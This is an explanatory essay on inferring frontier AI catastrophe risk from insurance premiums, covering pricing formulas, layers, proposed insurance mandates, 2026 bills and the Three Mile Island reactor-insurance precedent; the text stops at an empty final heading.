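# Insurance premiums as an independent estimate of frontier AI risk

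## What an insurance premium can reveal about risk

An insurer takes a fixed payment, the premium, and promises in return to cover a possible loss. To set a sensible premium in advance, the insurer needs some idea of how likely the loss is and how big it might be. The premium therefore contains information about the risk, even if the insurer never publishes a forecast. In the 1970s, people were already inferring the chance of a nuclear reactor accident from insurance premiums.

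The same idea applies to artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish their own assessments of how dangerous those models are. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes requiring them to insure against the harm their systems might do to others. Insurers would then have to put a price on that harm, and the price could serve as a second estimate of the risk, made by someone with different interests from the developer and, ideally, different information.

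An independent estimate is useful because developers have an incentive to report low risk, which can affect their reports even if nobody lies. A developer that reports a high risk invites regulatory scrutiny, worries its customers and may have to hold back a product, while reporting a low risk has no immediate downside. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, it also called a figure above two plausible. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section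 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording was defensible, and 1.97 is only slightly below 2, but the wording leaned toward lower risk, as one would expect given the developer's incentives.

An insurer that underestimates a risk pays the claims with its own money, and one that overestimates it loses the customer to a competitor. The economist William Wood argues in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* that premiums are worth studying because each is an educated guess by someone who gains from being right and suffers from being wrong. However, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that insurers entering a new market may deliberately charge too little, to win customers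 and to collect data on losses before their rivals do.

A second estimate is independent only if the estimator has some distance from the developer in interests, information and method. To be distant in interests, the estimator must not profit from a low estimate. METR relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but AI companies also give it access to their models and let it use them for free. An insurer has money at stake, but the developer is its customer and can look for a lower premium elsewhere.

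Getting enough information to price the risk is harder. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can read the conclusions but can't check them. By contrast, METR says the redactions to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. An insurer that prices a policy from a questionnaire the developer filled in would know less than METR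 did in any of these cases.

Independence of method means getting from the facts to the number in a different way. An insurer that uses the developer's tests and list of dangers will miss whatever the developer missed, and ten insurers that all use the same commercial model have produced only one independent estimate. Insurance has the most to offer on independence of interests. It may well do worse than a good outside audit on information and method because, as Trout concedes, nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the AI industry.

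### From a premium to a probability

The simplest policy pays a fixed sum L if a certain loss happens during the year, and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance of that loss is p, the expected loss (each possible payout times its probability, added up) is pL.

An insurer that charged only pL would be in trouble, because it also needs to have the money ready on the day of the claim. Let C be the capital it holds against the loss. The investors who supply C could keep it somewhere safe, so they want an extra yearly return, k, for leaving it where a claim might take it. That adds kC to the bill. Finally, a share e of every premium goes on commissions, salaries and other expenses, which leaves (1 − e)P to cover the rest. The premium is therefore

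P = (pL + kC) / (1 − e)

Insurers call the part of P above the expected loss the loading. *Pricing and allocation*, a chapter in a Casualty Actuarial Society monograph, builds premiums in the same way but leaves out expenses. In its worked example, an insurer has expected claims of 46.6 and total assets of 100, and its investors want a 15% annual return on the part of those assets they supply. The premium comes to 53.6. About 87 cents of each premium dollar is expected loss, so an estimate of expected loss based on that premium would be fairly close.

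With rare, large losses one can go very wrong indeed. Suppose an insurer charges $5 million for a policy that pays $100 million, holds the full $100 million in capital, and spends 30% of the premium on expenses. That leaves $3.5 million. Turning the formula around gives the implied probability, the chance of loss that fits the premium:

p = ((1 − e)P − kC) / L

If k is zero, all $3.5 million covers expected claims and p is 3.5%, or about one year in 29. If k is 2%, $2 million goes to capital and p falls to 1.5%. If k is 3%, $3 million goes to capital and p is 0.5%, or one year in 200. If k is 3.5%, nothing is left for expected claims, so an insurer who thought the loss practically impossible could still charge the same $5 million. The premium is consistent with all of these probabilities, and outsiders rarely see k.

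The premium still puts a ceiling on the insurer's implied estimate of the risk. Whatever k is, an insurer that sells this policy for $5 million loses money on average if the true chance is above 3.5%. Wood interprets premiums this way. The insurer has accepted a gamble that is profitable only below a certain probability, even if nobody at the company calculated it, just as drivers who don't wear seat belts reveal something about how they see danger. He adds that treating the figure as the insurer's actual belief requires assuming that insurers earn no more than normal profits and don't mind risk. The second assumption means setting k at zero, and few insurers sell catastrophe cover on those terms. If an insurer deliberately underprices the policy, the premium doesn't give a reliable ceiling either.

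The example is close to prices that insurers have floated for AI. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, reports from conversations in the industry that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a frontier developer might cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit, the most the policy can pay. Cyber policies typically cost 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. If expenses again take 30% of the premium, the AI prices imply a maximum annual probability of a full payout between 4.2% and 7%. These figures are not insurers' own estimates of the risk, because insurers add a substantial charge for uncertainty when they price a new kind of risk.

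### Layers

Few insurers want to carry a very large risk alone, so they divide it into layers. Each layer pays the part of a loss that falls between two amounts, such as $100 million and $200 million. A layer's rate on line is its premium divided by the most it can pay.

Layers are useful here because losses come in many sizes, and a single probability cannot describe them. An insurer pays the dollar of cover just above $150 million exactly when the total loss exceeds $150 million, so the expected cost of that dollar is one dollar times the probability of such a loss. Adding up the expected costs of all the dollars between the bottom and top of a layer gives the layer's expected loss. Wang (1996), in *Premium Calculation by Transforming the Layer Premium Density*, writes this sum as an integral. If S(x) is the probability that the loss exceeds x, the expected loss of a layer from a to b is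 the area under S between a and b.

We can calculate this sum for the insurer in *Pricing and allocation*, whose total claims can be 22, 28, 36, 40, 55, 65 or 100. The insurer always pays the first 22, which adds 22 to the expected loss. It pays the slice from 65 to 100 only in the worst case, which has a one in ten chance, so that slice adds 3.5. The seven slices add up to 46.6, the same expected loss as before.

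So a layer's expected loss divided by its width is the average chance that losses reach into it. With the price of every layer in a stack, we can sketch the curve of loss sizes and probabilities. The table below shows a stack with invented prices, again assuming 30% for expenses, and capital equal to each layer's full width. The middle row is the $5 million policy from above.

| Layer | Premium | Rate on line | Average chance if k = 0 | Average chance if k = 2% |
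|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $100 million | $8 million | 8% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| $100 to $200 million | $5 million | 5% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| $200 to $400 million | $6 million | 3% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The choice of k barely affects the implied chance of a loss in the lowest layers, but in the highest layers, where the catastrophes are, it shrinks that chance by a factor of 21. Real prices behave similarly. Wang notes that loading makes up most of the premium for extremely high layers, and that reinsurers tend to have a minimum rate on line, a floor below which they won't sell however remote the loss. Once prices reach that floor, they no longer fall as the loss becomes less likely.

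Insurers quote no price for coverage above the highest layer. Wood discusses how to interpret this refusal to sell. One could treat it as an infinite price, as if the insurer were certain of disaster. Or the insurer may think the loss very unlikely but still be unwilling to risk the company's survival on it. An outsider can't tell which is true from the refusal alone.

### Correlated losses and reinsurance

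The capital an insurer needs depends on whether its losses are independent or occur together. If it sells 100 policies of $100 million, each with an independent 1% chance of a claim per year, expected claims are $100 million a year, and capital of $500 million, or $5 million per policy, covers all but about one year in 1,900. If a single cause with a 1% chance of occurring would instead trigger all 100 policies together, expected claims are the same, but the insurer needs $10 billion in capital. With k at 3% and expenses at 30%, the premium per policy rises from $1.6 million to $5.7 million, although the risk to each customer is unchanged.

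AI could easily cause correlated losses, which hit many policies at once. A flaw in one widely used model might hurt thousands of businesses in the same week. There are also only a few frontier developers, so an insurer covering them has very few policies to pool.

Insurers pass on some of this risk through reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy. A reinsurer pools risks from around the world, such as Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes. This works well for losses that are large for one insurer but small for the world. If a loss is large for the world, reinsurance only moves the need for capital from the insurer to the reinsurer. Froot (2001) reports in *The market for catastrophe risk* that most insurers buy relatively little reinsurance against the largest events, and that its price is high compared with expected losses. He attributes this mainly to a restricted supply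 of capital and to reinsurers' market power.

The prices of catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a named disaster happens, allow a closer look at the loading. Bodoff and Gan (2013), in *An Analysis of the Market Price of Cat Bonds*, fitted prices from 1998 to 2008 to a constant plus a multiple of the expected loss. A bond with an expected loss of 1% a year would have cost about 5.7% for American wind and 4.1% for European wind. Most of that difference comes from the constant, which they interpret as the return on capital. It is higher for American wind because investors already carry so much American hurricane risk that they charge more to take on extra. The multiple was about 2.4 for both. They guess that the multiple compensates investors for uncertainty about the expected loss itself. The simple formula leaves out this charge, which could be very large for AI.

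The loading also varies from year to year. Froot (2007) compared prices before and after the hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma of 2005. The price of cover for American hurricane losses above $30 billion rose from about 1 times the modelled expected loss to 5.1 times, and the price of earthquake cover above $15 billion rose from 1.7 times to 3.5 times. Investors may have revised their view of hurricane risk, but the storms gave them no reason to revise their view of earthquake risk. Assuming a fixed loading would therefore have led to the false conclusion that the chance of an earthquake had at least doubled in a year. More likely, the storms had used up capital. *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* (1999), which draws on 25 years of contracts, finds that a shortage of capital explains prices after a disaster better than revised expectations do.

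In ordinary lines of insurance, insurers can use claims experience to correct a bad estimate of risk. They watch the loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums earned, and Trout gives 40% to 60% as the usual target. For rare losses, the ratio stays at zero for years, and insurers learn very little from it. The probability of twenty years without a claim is 90% if the yearly chance of a loss is 0.5%, and still 49% if the yearly chance is 3.5%.

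### Four questions about any premium

Since the number alone settles so little, one has to look at the market that produced it.

Trout reviews cover for cyber attacks, pandemics, reactor accidents and terrorism, and finds that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they know about but can't measure, and badly with those they haven't thought of. Life insurers had included pandemics in their models before Covid-19, but many insurers that covered income lost when businesses closed had not considered long lockdowns and took heavy losses.

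An insurer can estimate an industry's total losses correctly and still charge a careful firm and a reckless one the same premium. That may be enough to keep the insurer profitable, but it is not much help to someone assessing a particular developer. Trout accepts that insurers may have to base AI premiums on crude signs such as a company's size and the sectors that use its products.

A premium reflects the risk of the worst losses only if the insurer would have to pay for them with its own money. Under a $100 million limit, the insurer loses the same amount whether the harm is $100 million or $100 billion, so it has no reason to work out the odds of the larger figure. A backstop, meaning a government promise to pay above a certain amount or a legal cap on liability, has the same effect. A captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, puts up the developer's own money, so its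 premium is the developer's own estimate of the risk rather than an independent one.

A premium can reveal the risk of a harm only if the policy covers that harm. Insurers can exclude whole kinds of loss, and they tend to exclude catastrophes. Even without exclusions, liability insurance pays only what the insured firm legally owes to other people. Trout mentions the gradual closure of local newsrooms, to which online advertising, social media and changing business models all contributed. No court could determine who owed what to whom, so no liability premium would have included that loss.

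## Proposals to make frontier AI developers buy insurance

Without a requirement, frontier developers have little reason to insure against a catastrophe. If the damages exceed everything a company owns, it goes bankrupt and the victims share what is left, so cover above that amount would mostly protect people other than its shareholders. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A large developer can pay for smaller losses itself. *investigating an insurance for ai startup*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes frontier labs as poor customers because they are large and have a big information advantage over any insurer.

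A price for catastrophic AI risk will probably exist only if a law makes developers buy insurance against it. Proposals for such a law differ in who must buy insurance, how much, and from whom, and these choices affect what anyone could learn from the price.

### Insurance without liability

Making developers buy liability insurance achieves little if the law rarely holds them liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) make this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a response to a group advising California. The group's draft had suggested that encouraging insurance might push companies to give more weight to public safety. Weil and Arnold reply that premiums will stop tracking risk if gaps in the law, a safe harbor or weak enforcement spare developers from paying for harm, even where a state makes insurance compulsory.

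A developer's insurance premium could be far below the harm its models are expected to cause. Suppose the models have a 1% chance per year of causing $1 billion of harm, an expected harm of $10 million a year. Courts would hold the developer liable only half the time, and would then make it pay 60% of the damage and leave the rest to the companies that deployed the models. The insurer would therefore expect to pay $3 million a year. Someone who treated the premium as the expected harm would estimate the chance of the accident at 0.3%. A complete safe harbor would reduce the expected payout to zero without making the models any safer.

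Trout's 2024 plan, which he models on nuclear power law, would close most of this gap. It covers what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure or threat, or what the event harmed, such as critical infrastructure. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. It would also be exclusive, so the developer alone would owe damages. In the example, these two rules bring the insurer's expected payout back up to $10 million.

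Trout would also cap the liability. He argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that a cap much above $200 billion probably wouldn't make developers any more careful. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so compulsory insurance with a cap well above the developer's assets would still make more money available for claims than there is today. But liability premiums would not reflect any harm above the cap.

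The plan rests partly on Trout's expectation that the most successful developers will be the ones that most underestimate the danger, because they hold back least. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who overvalued the prize. Insurers face the same curse, since customers choose whichever insurer charges least, and Trout suggests that insurers protect themselves by adding a charge for uncertainty. If he is right, developers' risk estimates will tend to be too low and insurers' too high, and the true risk may lie between them. This depends on insurers not cutting prices to gain market share.

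He expects insurers to monitor the developers they cover and to work out how accidents could happen, since past losses will be too few to extrapolate from. The definition also includes near misses. If these did some smaller harm, the insurer would have a few claims to learn from before the first catastrophe.

Weil and Arnold prefer liability to a tax on AI risk because, in their view, it isn't feasible to measure the risk in advance. This is a reason to doubt that premiums would be good estimates, since insurers also have to set them in advance. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, answers that an insurer doesn't need the precise probability of a catastrophe, only a price it is prepared to commit to, and that it can charge more where evidence is thin. This is a good argument that insurers could sell the policies, but a weaker one that their prices would be good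 estimates, because the thinner the evidence, the more of the premium is loading.

### Who pays for the worst losses

Weil wants insurers to do the work that several American proposals assign to private auditors. Under those proposals, developers would choose and pay their own auditors. He compares this to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop among credit-rating agencies for a lenient rating. An insurer could hire the same specialists and would lose money if they were wrong. Its policy would run for a year and cover the whole company. A new frontier training run, a decision to release a model's weights, or capabilities beyond those already evaluated would require the insurer to reassess the risk. The insurer's estimate could then keep up with the technology even if annual reports do not.

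Weil limits the claim to what he calls the insurable layer. A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too, so the insurer has no more at stake in those losses than a paid auditor, and Weil doesn't expect the premium to reflect them. He would therefore also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. If these assessments were public, they might be more informative than the premium, because readers could see the insurer's estimate without having to guess the loading (the markup over expected losses).

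Other plans use public money to cover the worst losses. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes three tiers: compulsory private liability insurance for frontier developers, an industry-run pool for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and federally backed reinsurance for extreme events. Stetler hopes this would make safety practices a condition of insurance. However, private premiums would reflect extreme events only to the extent that private insurers kept some of that risk. The government would set the price of the rest, and it could keep charging too little because the losses would not put it out of business.

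*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also puts private money first and government money last. It adds that the government could give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of frontier models, such as scores for how much a model helps with biological or cyber attacks. No private evaluator could produce these scores. They could improve the estimate of risk by giving insurers evidence that did not come from the developer, which most of these designs lack.

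### Two mandates compared

In his December 2025 article, Trout compares a law he thinks would achieve little with one he recommends.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers, and companies that deploy their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | A wide variety, including small and frequent accidents | Specific catastrophes named in the law |
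| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may write in many | None for failures of critical infrastructure, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or for systemic risks from AI agents |
| Who may insure | Any insurer, including a developer's own captive | No pure captives, and only insurers with a strong credit rating, such as an A from the agency AM Best |

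Trout expects plenty of insurers to sell coverage under the broad mandate. Several excess and surplus insurers, which specialize in unusual risks, would probably compete. Uncertainty would raise their prices, though they would also have reason to charge less to attract customers and gather claims data. Most would make only some effort to price the risk beforehand, then wait to see what claims came in. Financially weaker insurers might undercut the rest if the law didn't require a strong credit rating.

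These insurers would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if the law let them. If it didn't, catastrophes would still be a small part of a policy that mostly covered ordinary accidents. One industry insider told Trout that insurers might at best form a working group on catastrophes, and at worst add them to the duties of someone who was already busy. The largest AI companies would use their captives instead of buying insurance on the market. The broad mandate would therefore produce prices set by competing firms with money at stake, but those prices would mostly reflect the risk of ordinary accidents and would not cover the most important developers.

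The narrow mandate covers the right harms and applies to the right developers, but finding a seller is difficult. Trout thinks a few major insurers might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of this cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, the range insurers had mentioned to him. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million.

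These prices are far above those of ordinary cyber policies, but Trout adds that cyber cover for very large and complex risks occasionally costs ten times the usual rate, or up to 5% of the limit. Technology errors and omissions cover, which pays when a technology company's product or service fails a client, typically costs 0.3% to 3%. The low end of the AI range is therefore twice the top of the usual technology range, but only slightly above the most expensive cyber policies. These comparisons suggest that the insurers Trout spoke to treated frontier AI as a very bad risk of a kind they already knew. Trout calls any price above 10% exorbitant.

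This is thin evidence. Trout doesn't name the insurers, and the policy they were discussing doesn't exist. An insurer that only mentions a price in conversation loses nothing if the price is wrong. Trout also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that would probably benefit from compulsory cover. Trout, Dattani and Kvist say in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that AIUC develops the standards, audits and risk models insurers need to price AI. Trout says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he completed the research before he joined AIUC and that AIUC did not fund it. It isn't clear whether AIUC's interests would push the 6% to 10% figure up or down, since a high price makes the risk look serious but also makes the insurance look unattractive.

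The $2 billion limit is four times the $500 million at which Trout expects trouble, and the $200 billion in his earlier discussion of liability caps is 400 times that amount. He knows that ordinary insurers wouldn't cover the difference. He wants the mandate to create a new, specialized insurer with so much to lose that it would have to act before it saw how things turned out.

A narrow mandate with a limit of about $300 million might be better for somebody who only wants the estimate. Almost any of the named catastrophes would exhaust the policy, so it would work much like the fixed-sum policy in the previous section, and its price would cap the implied risk in the same way. Several insurers might also quote, which would show how far they disagreed. But the price would not indicate how bad the catastrophe might be, and victims would receive far less than under Trout's plan. The insurers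 would also have less reason to study the danger closely, so there is a trade-off between several estimates and one careful one.

### Captives, mutuals and joint underwriting associations

Captives are common among major corporations, and Trout names Google and Microsoft as examples. A captive saves its parent company an outside insurer's markup and some paperwork, and lets the parent share less information. But its premium reflects only the developer's own estimate of the risk.

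Captives can buy reinsurance directly, and a reinsurer with no ties to the parent company would set its price independently. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for groups of companies with similar AI risks. They would keep routine losses in a captive or a group insurer and buy reinsurance for larger ones. The outside price would then apply to the larger losses, which matter most here. A law that allowed captives but required them to buy a certain amount of independent reinsurance would lose less information than one that simply allowed them, but it would face the same shortage of sellers.

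Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose that frontier developers form one. It would enforce standards, review its members' incidents and pool safety research. They argue that courts are slow and poorly equipped for this work, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

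A mutual could know far more than an ordinary insurer. In his 2025 article, Trout suggests that developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear companies do in similar programs. Its independence is more doubtful. Trout argues that no single member would control the board. That would make the mutual independent of each developer, but not of developers as a group, who would all prefer the public to think that frontier AI is safe. Because a disaster caused by one developer would damage the whole industry's reputation, they would have good reason to police one another, but this would not encourage them to publish an alarming risk estimate.

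The total premium would be hard to interpret even if every member were honest, because it would mainly reflect how much cash the members wanted in reserve. Suppose five developers each pay a mutual $40 million a year. Mutuals return surpluses to their policyholders, so if nobody makes a claim, the mutual can return most of the $200 million. If it had charged each developer $80 million, it could have returned the extra as well, and the developers would have ended the year in nearly the same position.

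How the mutual divides the total among its members would be more informative. If it charges one developer twice as much as another of the same size, people who understand the technology, and whose employers would share the bill, have judged that developer to be about twice as risky. Rivals may exaggerate each other's risks, but they can't all lower their own shares, because the shares have to add up to the total. So the mutual's rates might be a good guide to the developers' relative risk but a poor one to their overall risk. Outsiders could use the rates only if the mutual published them.

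Developers might form a mutual insurer without a law requiring them to buy insurance. Benjamin Friedman, writing for Lawfare, proposes making frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay. On the Oxford Law Blogs (2025), he suggests that this could lead them to set up a mutual, as many of the largest American law firms have done. Each developer could have to pay for damage caused by a reckless competitor, so the members would have more reason to set premiums that match each developer's relative risk.

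If the industry failed to cooperate, Trout would have the government threaten to create a joint underwriting association, through which insurers collectively cover a risk that the normal market won't take. Regulators have to approve such an association and can force insurers to join. The insurers who owned it would have no stake in the success of AI, apart from any shares they held, so it would be more independent of developers than a mutual, but it would also have less information. Trout expects its premiums to be substantially higher than a mutual's and its relationship with developers to be more adversarial.

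Either kind of insurer would almost certainly be a monopoly. Trout counts this as an advantage, because a monopolist keeps the full benefit of its research into preventing losses, which competing insurers could copy. But it also makes the premium harder to interpret, because an association with no rivals can overcharge customers who must buy. Its premium would still be a rough upper limit on the risk it perceived, but there would be no second quote to show how far the premium exceeded that risk. In 2024 Trout suggested that regulators could control premiums, or that developers could insure themselves through a mutual. Controlled premiums would partly reflect the regulator's opinion. Having both a mutual and an association would help. In nuclear power, a mutual competes with the insurers' joint company for some kinds of cover.

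A monopoly also makes the liability rule more important. Where victims must prove negligence, courts in practice compare a company's conduct with industry norms. Trout warns that an insurer covering the whole industry could limit its claims by keeping standards low. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm whatever the standards were.

A government could also collect several estimates without any insurance being sold. Carpenter's *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026) notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would make insurers think about dangers they might otherwise overlook, and different insurers could give different answers. But as with the prices Trout heard in conversation, nobody would lose money by being wrong. AI Frontiers'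 *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) instead proposes catastrophe bonds, which would put investors' money at risk.

### Bills in 2026

American lawmakers have moved closer to making AI developers liable for harm than to requiring them to buy insurance. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals as of early December 2026 and mentions no duty to insure in any of them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes draft House legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

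By Weil and Arnold's reasoning, insurance can track risk only if developers face this kind of liability. Liability alone would not produce a catastrophe premium, because the largest developers could still use captive insurers and any developer could still leave victims to bear losses beyond its assets.

The other two bills rely on independent verification organizations, the private auditors that Weil criticizes. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Weil wrote in July, before Trahan revised her bill, that Congress could connect the auditing in FRONTIER to insurance with a single amendment. The White House is also relying on auditors for now, and its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external ones. The first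 outside estimates of risk that American policy requires will therefore probably come from firms that the developers pay and that owe nothing if a catastrophe happens.

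## Reactor insurance and the Three Mile Island accident

Insurers have priced the worst accidents of a new technology before. In 1957, American insurers began covering nuclear power plants for harm to the public, before the plants had caused any. The government later published its own estimate of the danger. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and outsiders could compare the insurers' prices and the government's estimate with a real accident.

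Insurers started with very little information about reactor risk. Butler recalls in *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* that a $5 million liability policy was a big one in the mid-1950s, while reactor owners were asking for $50 million to $100 million. Insurers formed two pools, which by 1959 had 246 member companies and offered $60 million per plant. Experts whom the Atomic Energy Commission consulted in 1957 either declined to put odds on a serious accident or suggested somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion a year for each large reactor. Butler concedes that the insurers' pricing was largely "flying by the seat of your pants". The two pools charged identical rates, as McClure notes in *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance*, so the 246 insurers together produced a single estimate.

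### Denenberg's calculation

Herbert Denenberg, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, used those rates in November 1973 to work out the odds of an accident. He presented the result at a licensing hearing for Three Mile Island.

He had already taken a side against reactors two months earlier, when he told The Daily Collegian (1973), Penn State's student newspaper, that an accident might kill five million people and that reactors probably shouldn't be built at all. In the same interview, he misread an insurance figure. He thought college reactors must be especially risky because insurers would cover them for only $250,000, compared with $95 million for a utility's reactor. But Butler explains that federal protection for colleges began above $250,000, so they had little reason to buy more. The pools' minimum price for research reactors was half the minimum for power reactors.

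His testimony was more careful. According to Wood, Denenberg found that insurers charged $32,500 a year for the first $1 million of cover on a typical reactor, and less for each further million, until the price leveled off at $1,000. He assumed that expenses took 42% of every premium, leaving 58% for claims. For the last millions of cover, that left $580 per $1 million, which implies a yearly chance of 0.00058, or about 1 in 1,700, of a loss that large. (The text of Wood's draft misprints this as 0.0058, but his table is correct.) This calculation uses the premium formula with no charge for capital.

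Wood applied the same method to every layer. The last column below shows each chance multiplied by 500 reactor-years, roughly the American total at the time of the accident. A reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year.

| Layer of cover | Premium per $1 million | Left for claims | Implied yearly chance | Losses expected in 500 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $32,500 | $18,850 | 1 in 53 | 9.4 |
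| $2 to $5 million | $16,250 | $9,425 | 1 in 106 | 4.7 |
| $6 to $10 million | $6,500 | $3,770 | 1 in 265 | 1.9 |
| $11 to $20 million | $3,250 | $1,885 | 1 in 530 | 0.9 |
| $21 to $40 million | $1,625 | $943 | 1 in 1,060 | 0.5 |
| $41 to $95 million | $1,000 | $580 | 1 in 1,700 | 0.3 |

The full $95 million of cover cost $250,000 a year, about 0.26% of the limit. Insurers have mentioned rates of 6% to 10% for AI catastrophe cover, which is more than 20 times as expensive.

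### The government's estimate and the accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. The study's engineers listed the events that could start an accident and traced each one through a tree of further failures, assigning a probability to every branch. They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and expected most melts to cause no immediate deaths. Wood points out that nobody can be sure the list is complete, and that anything missing from it makes the estimated risk too low.

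*Low Probability Events and Determining Acceptable Risk* (Jackson and Kunreuther, 1981) describes how the NRC required an emergency cooling system and, once satisfied with it, left core overheating out of the accidents it tested a plant against for licensing. A serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led to new fire rules, but the NRC still left core overheating out. The insurers couldn't ignore an accident in this way because they had promised to pay for nearly any release of radiation, including one that nobody had thought of.

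Wood reports that insurers settled the damage claims from Three Mile Island for $25 million. The Reactor Safety Study implied that an accident this expensive would happen once in 33,000 reactor-years, while the premiums implied once in 1,060. The accident happened after about 500 reactor-years. The chance of seeing one that early was 1.5% if the study was right and about 38% if the premiums were right. Wood concludes that the insurers had underestimated the risk by a factor of two, although the usual complaint was that they were too cautious. By the time he wrote, the NRC had withdrawn the study as an official document because its findings were unreliable.

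Like the insurers, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, estimated the risk better than the government did. After checking the engineers' work, it published rough corrections to the study in 1977 that raised the expected damage by a factor of about 60. Wood estimated that the accident justified a factor of 66. Unlike the insurers, the group had no money at stake.

One accident is also very little evidence. A standard 95% confidence interval for one event in 500 reactor-years runs from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. That casts doubt on a rate of 1 in 33,000 but doesn't distinguish 1 in 1,060 from 1 in 5,000. The size of the loss was uncertain too. In 1981 the insurers had paid or settled about $28 million and were holding another $50 million in reserve. If they ended up paying all of it, the accident belongs in the top layer of the table, and the premiums were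 wrong by a factor of more than three.

The estimates from the lower layers were much less accurate. At a rate of 1 in 53 per reactor-year, the insurers should have seen about nine losses of $1 million or more in 500 reactor-years, but they saw one. All the other reactor incidents together had cost the liability insurers less than $350,000. The first $1 million of coverage also has to pay for every small claim and the legal costs of fighting it, but those costs are far too small to explain the gap.

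The insurers seem to have been about right on how much money they needed in total, but wrong about which losses would use it up. At the 1973 prices, 500 reactor-years would have brought in $72.5 million for claims, and the actual bill was between $25 million and $78 million. The comparison is rough because many of the early reactors were small and paid less.

### A rule from the 1950s

Butler's account explains the odd shape of the table. The pools judged each reactor individually only when pricing the first $1 million of cover. They started from an imaginary reference reactor and adjusted for the actual reactor's type, use, power, location and containment, the shell meant to hold in any radiation. After that, in Butler's words, "the rules take over". Each of the next four millions cost 50% of the first, and the price per million then fell in steps to 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5% of the first. For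 a reactor whose first million cost $56,000, these rates give $364,000 for $60 million of cover, which matches the highest quotation Butler reports. With a first million at $32,500, they give every price in Wood's table except the last.

So the six probabilities in the table contain only one judgment about the reactor. Insurers chose the ratios between them in the 1950s, when they had no claims to learn from. They set the price for the layer that Three Mile Island reached at 5% of the price of the first million. If the pools had picked 10%, Wood would have found odds of 1 in 530, an almost perfect forecast, and if they had picked 4%, he would have found about 1 in 1,330.

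The last price does not follow the rule, which gives $812.50, because the pools never charged a power reactor less than $1,000 per million. Wood quotes the pools' general manager as saying that no company would tie up its resources for less. Any reactor whose first million cost $40,000 or less would therefore have had the same last price, and Denenberg's method would have given it the same 1 in 1,700, however safe it was.

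The minimum was mainly a charge for the use of capital. Butler writes that an underwriter must be paid something for putting large sums at risk, however remote the hazard, and that the pools looked at what banks charge for promising a loan that the customer may never draw. Banks charged between 0.25% and 0.5% a year, well above the pools' minimum of 0.1%. But the minimum can't have been purely a charge for capital, because a million dollars of cover commits the same capital for a power station as for a university laboratory, and the laboratory's minimum was only $500.

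Wood accepts that the flat price probably makes 1 in 1,700 an overestimate of what insurers believed. His comparison with Three Mile Island is more reliable, because $25 million fell in a layer priced above the minimum.

### Using the whole premium

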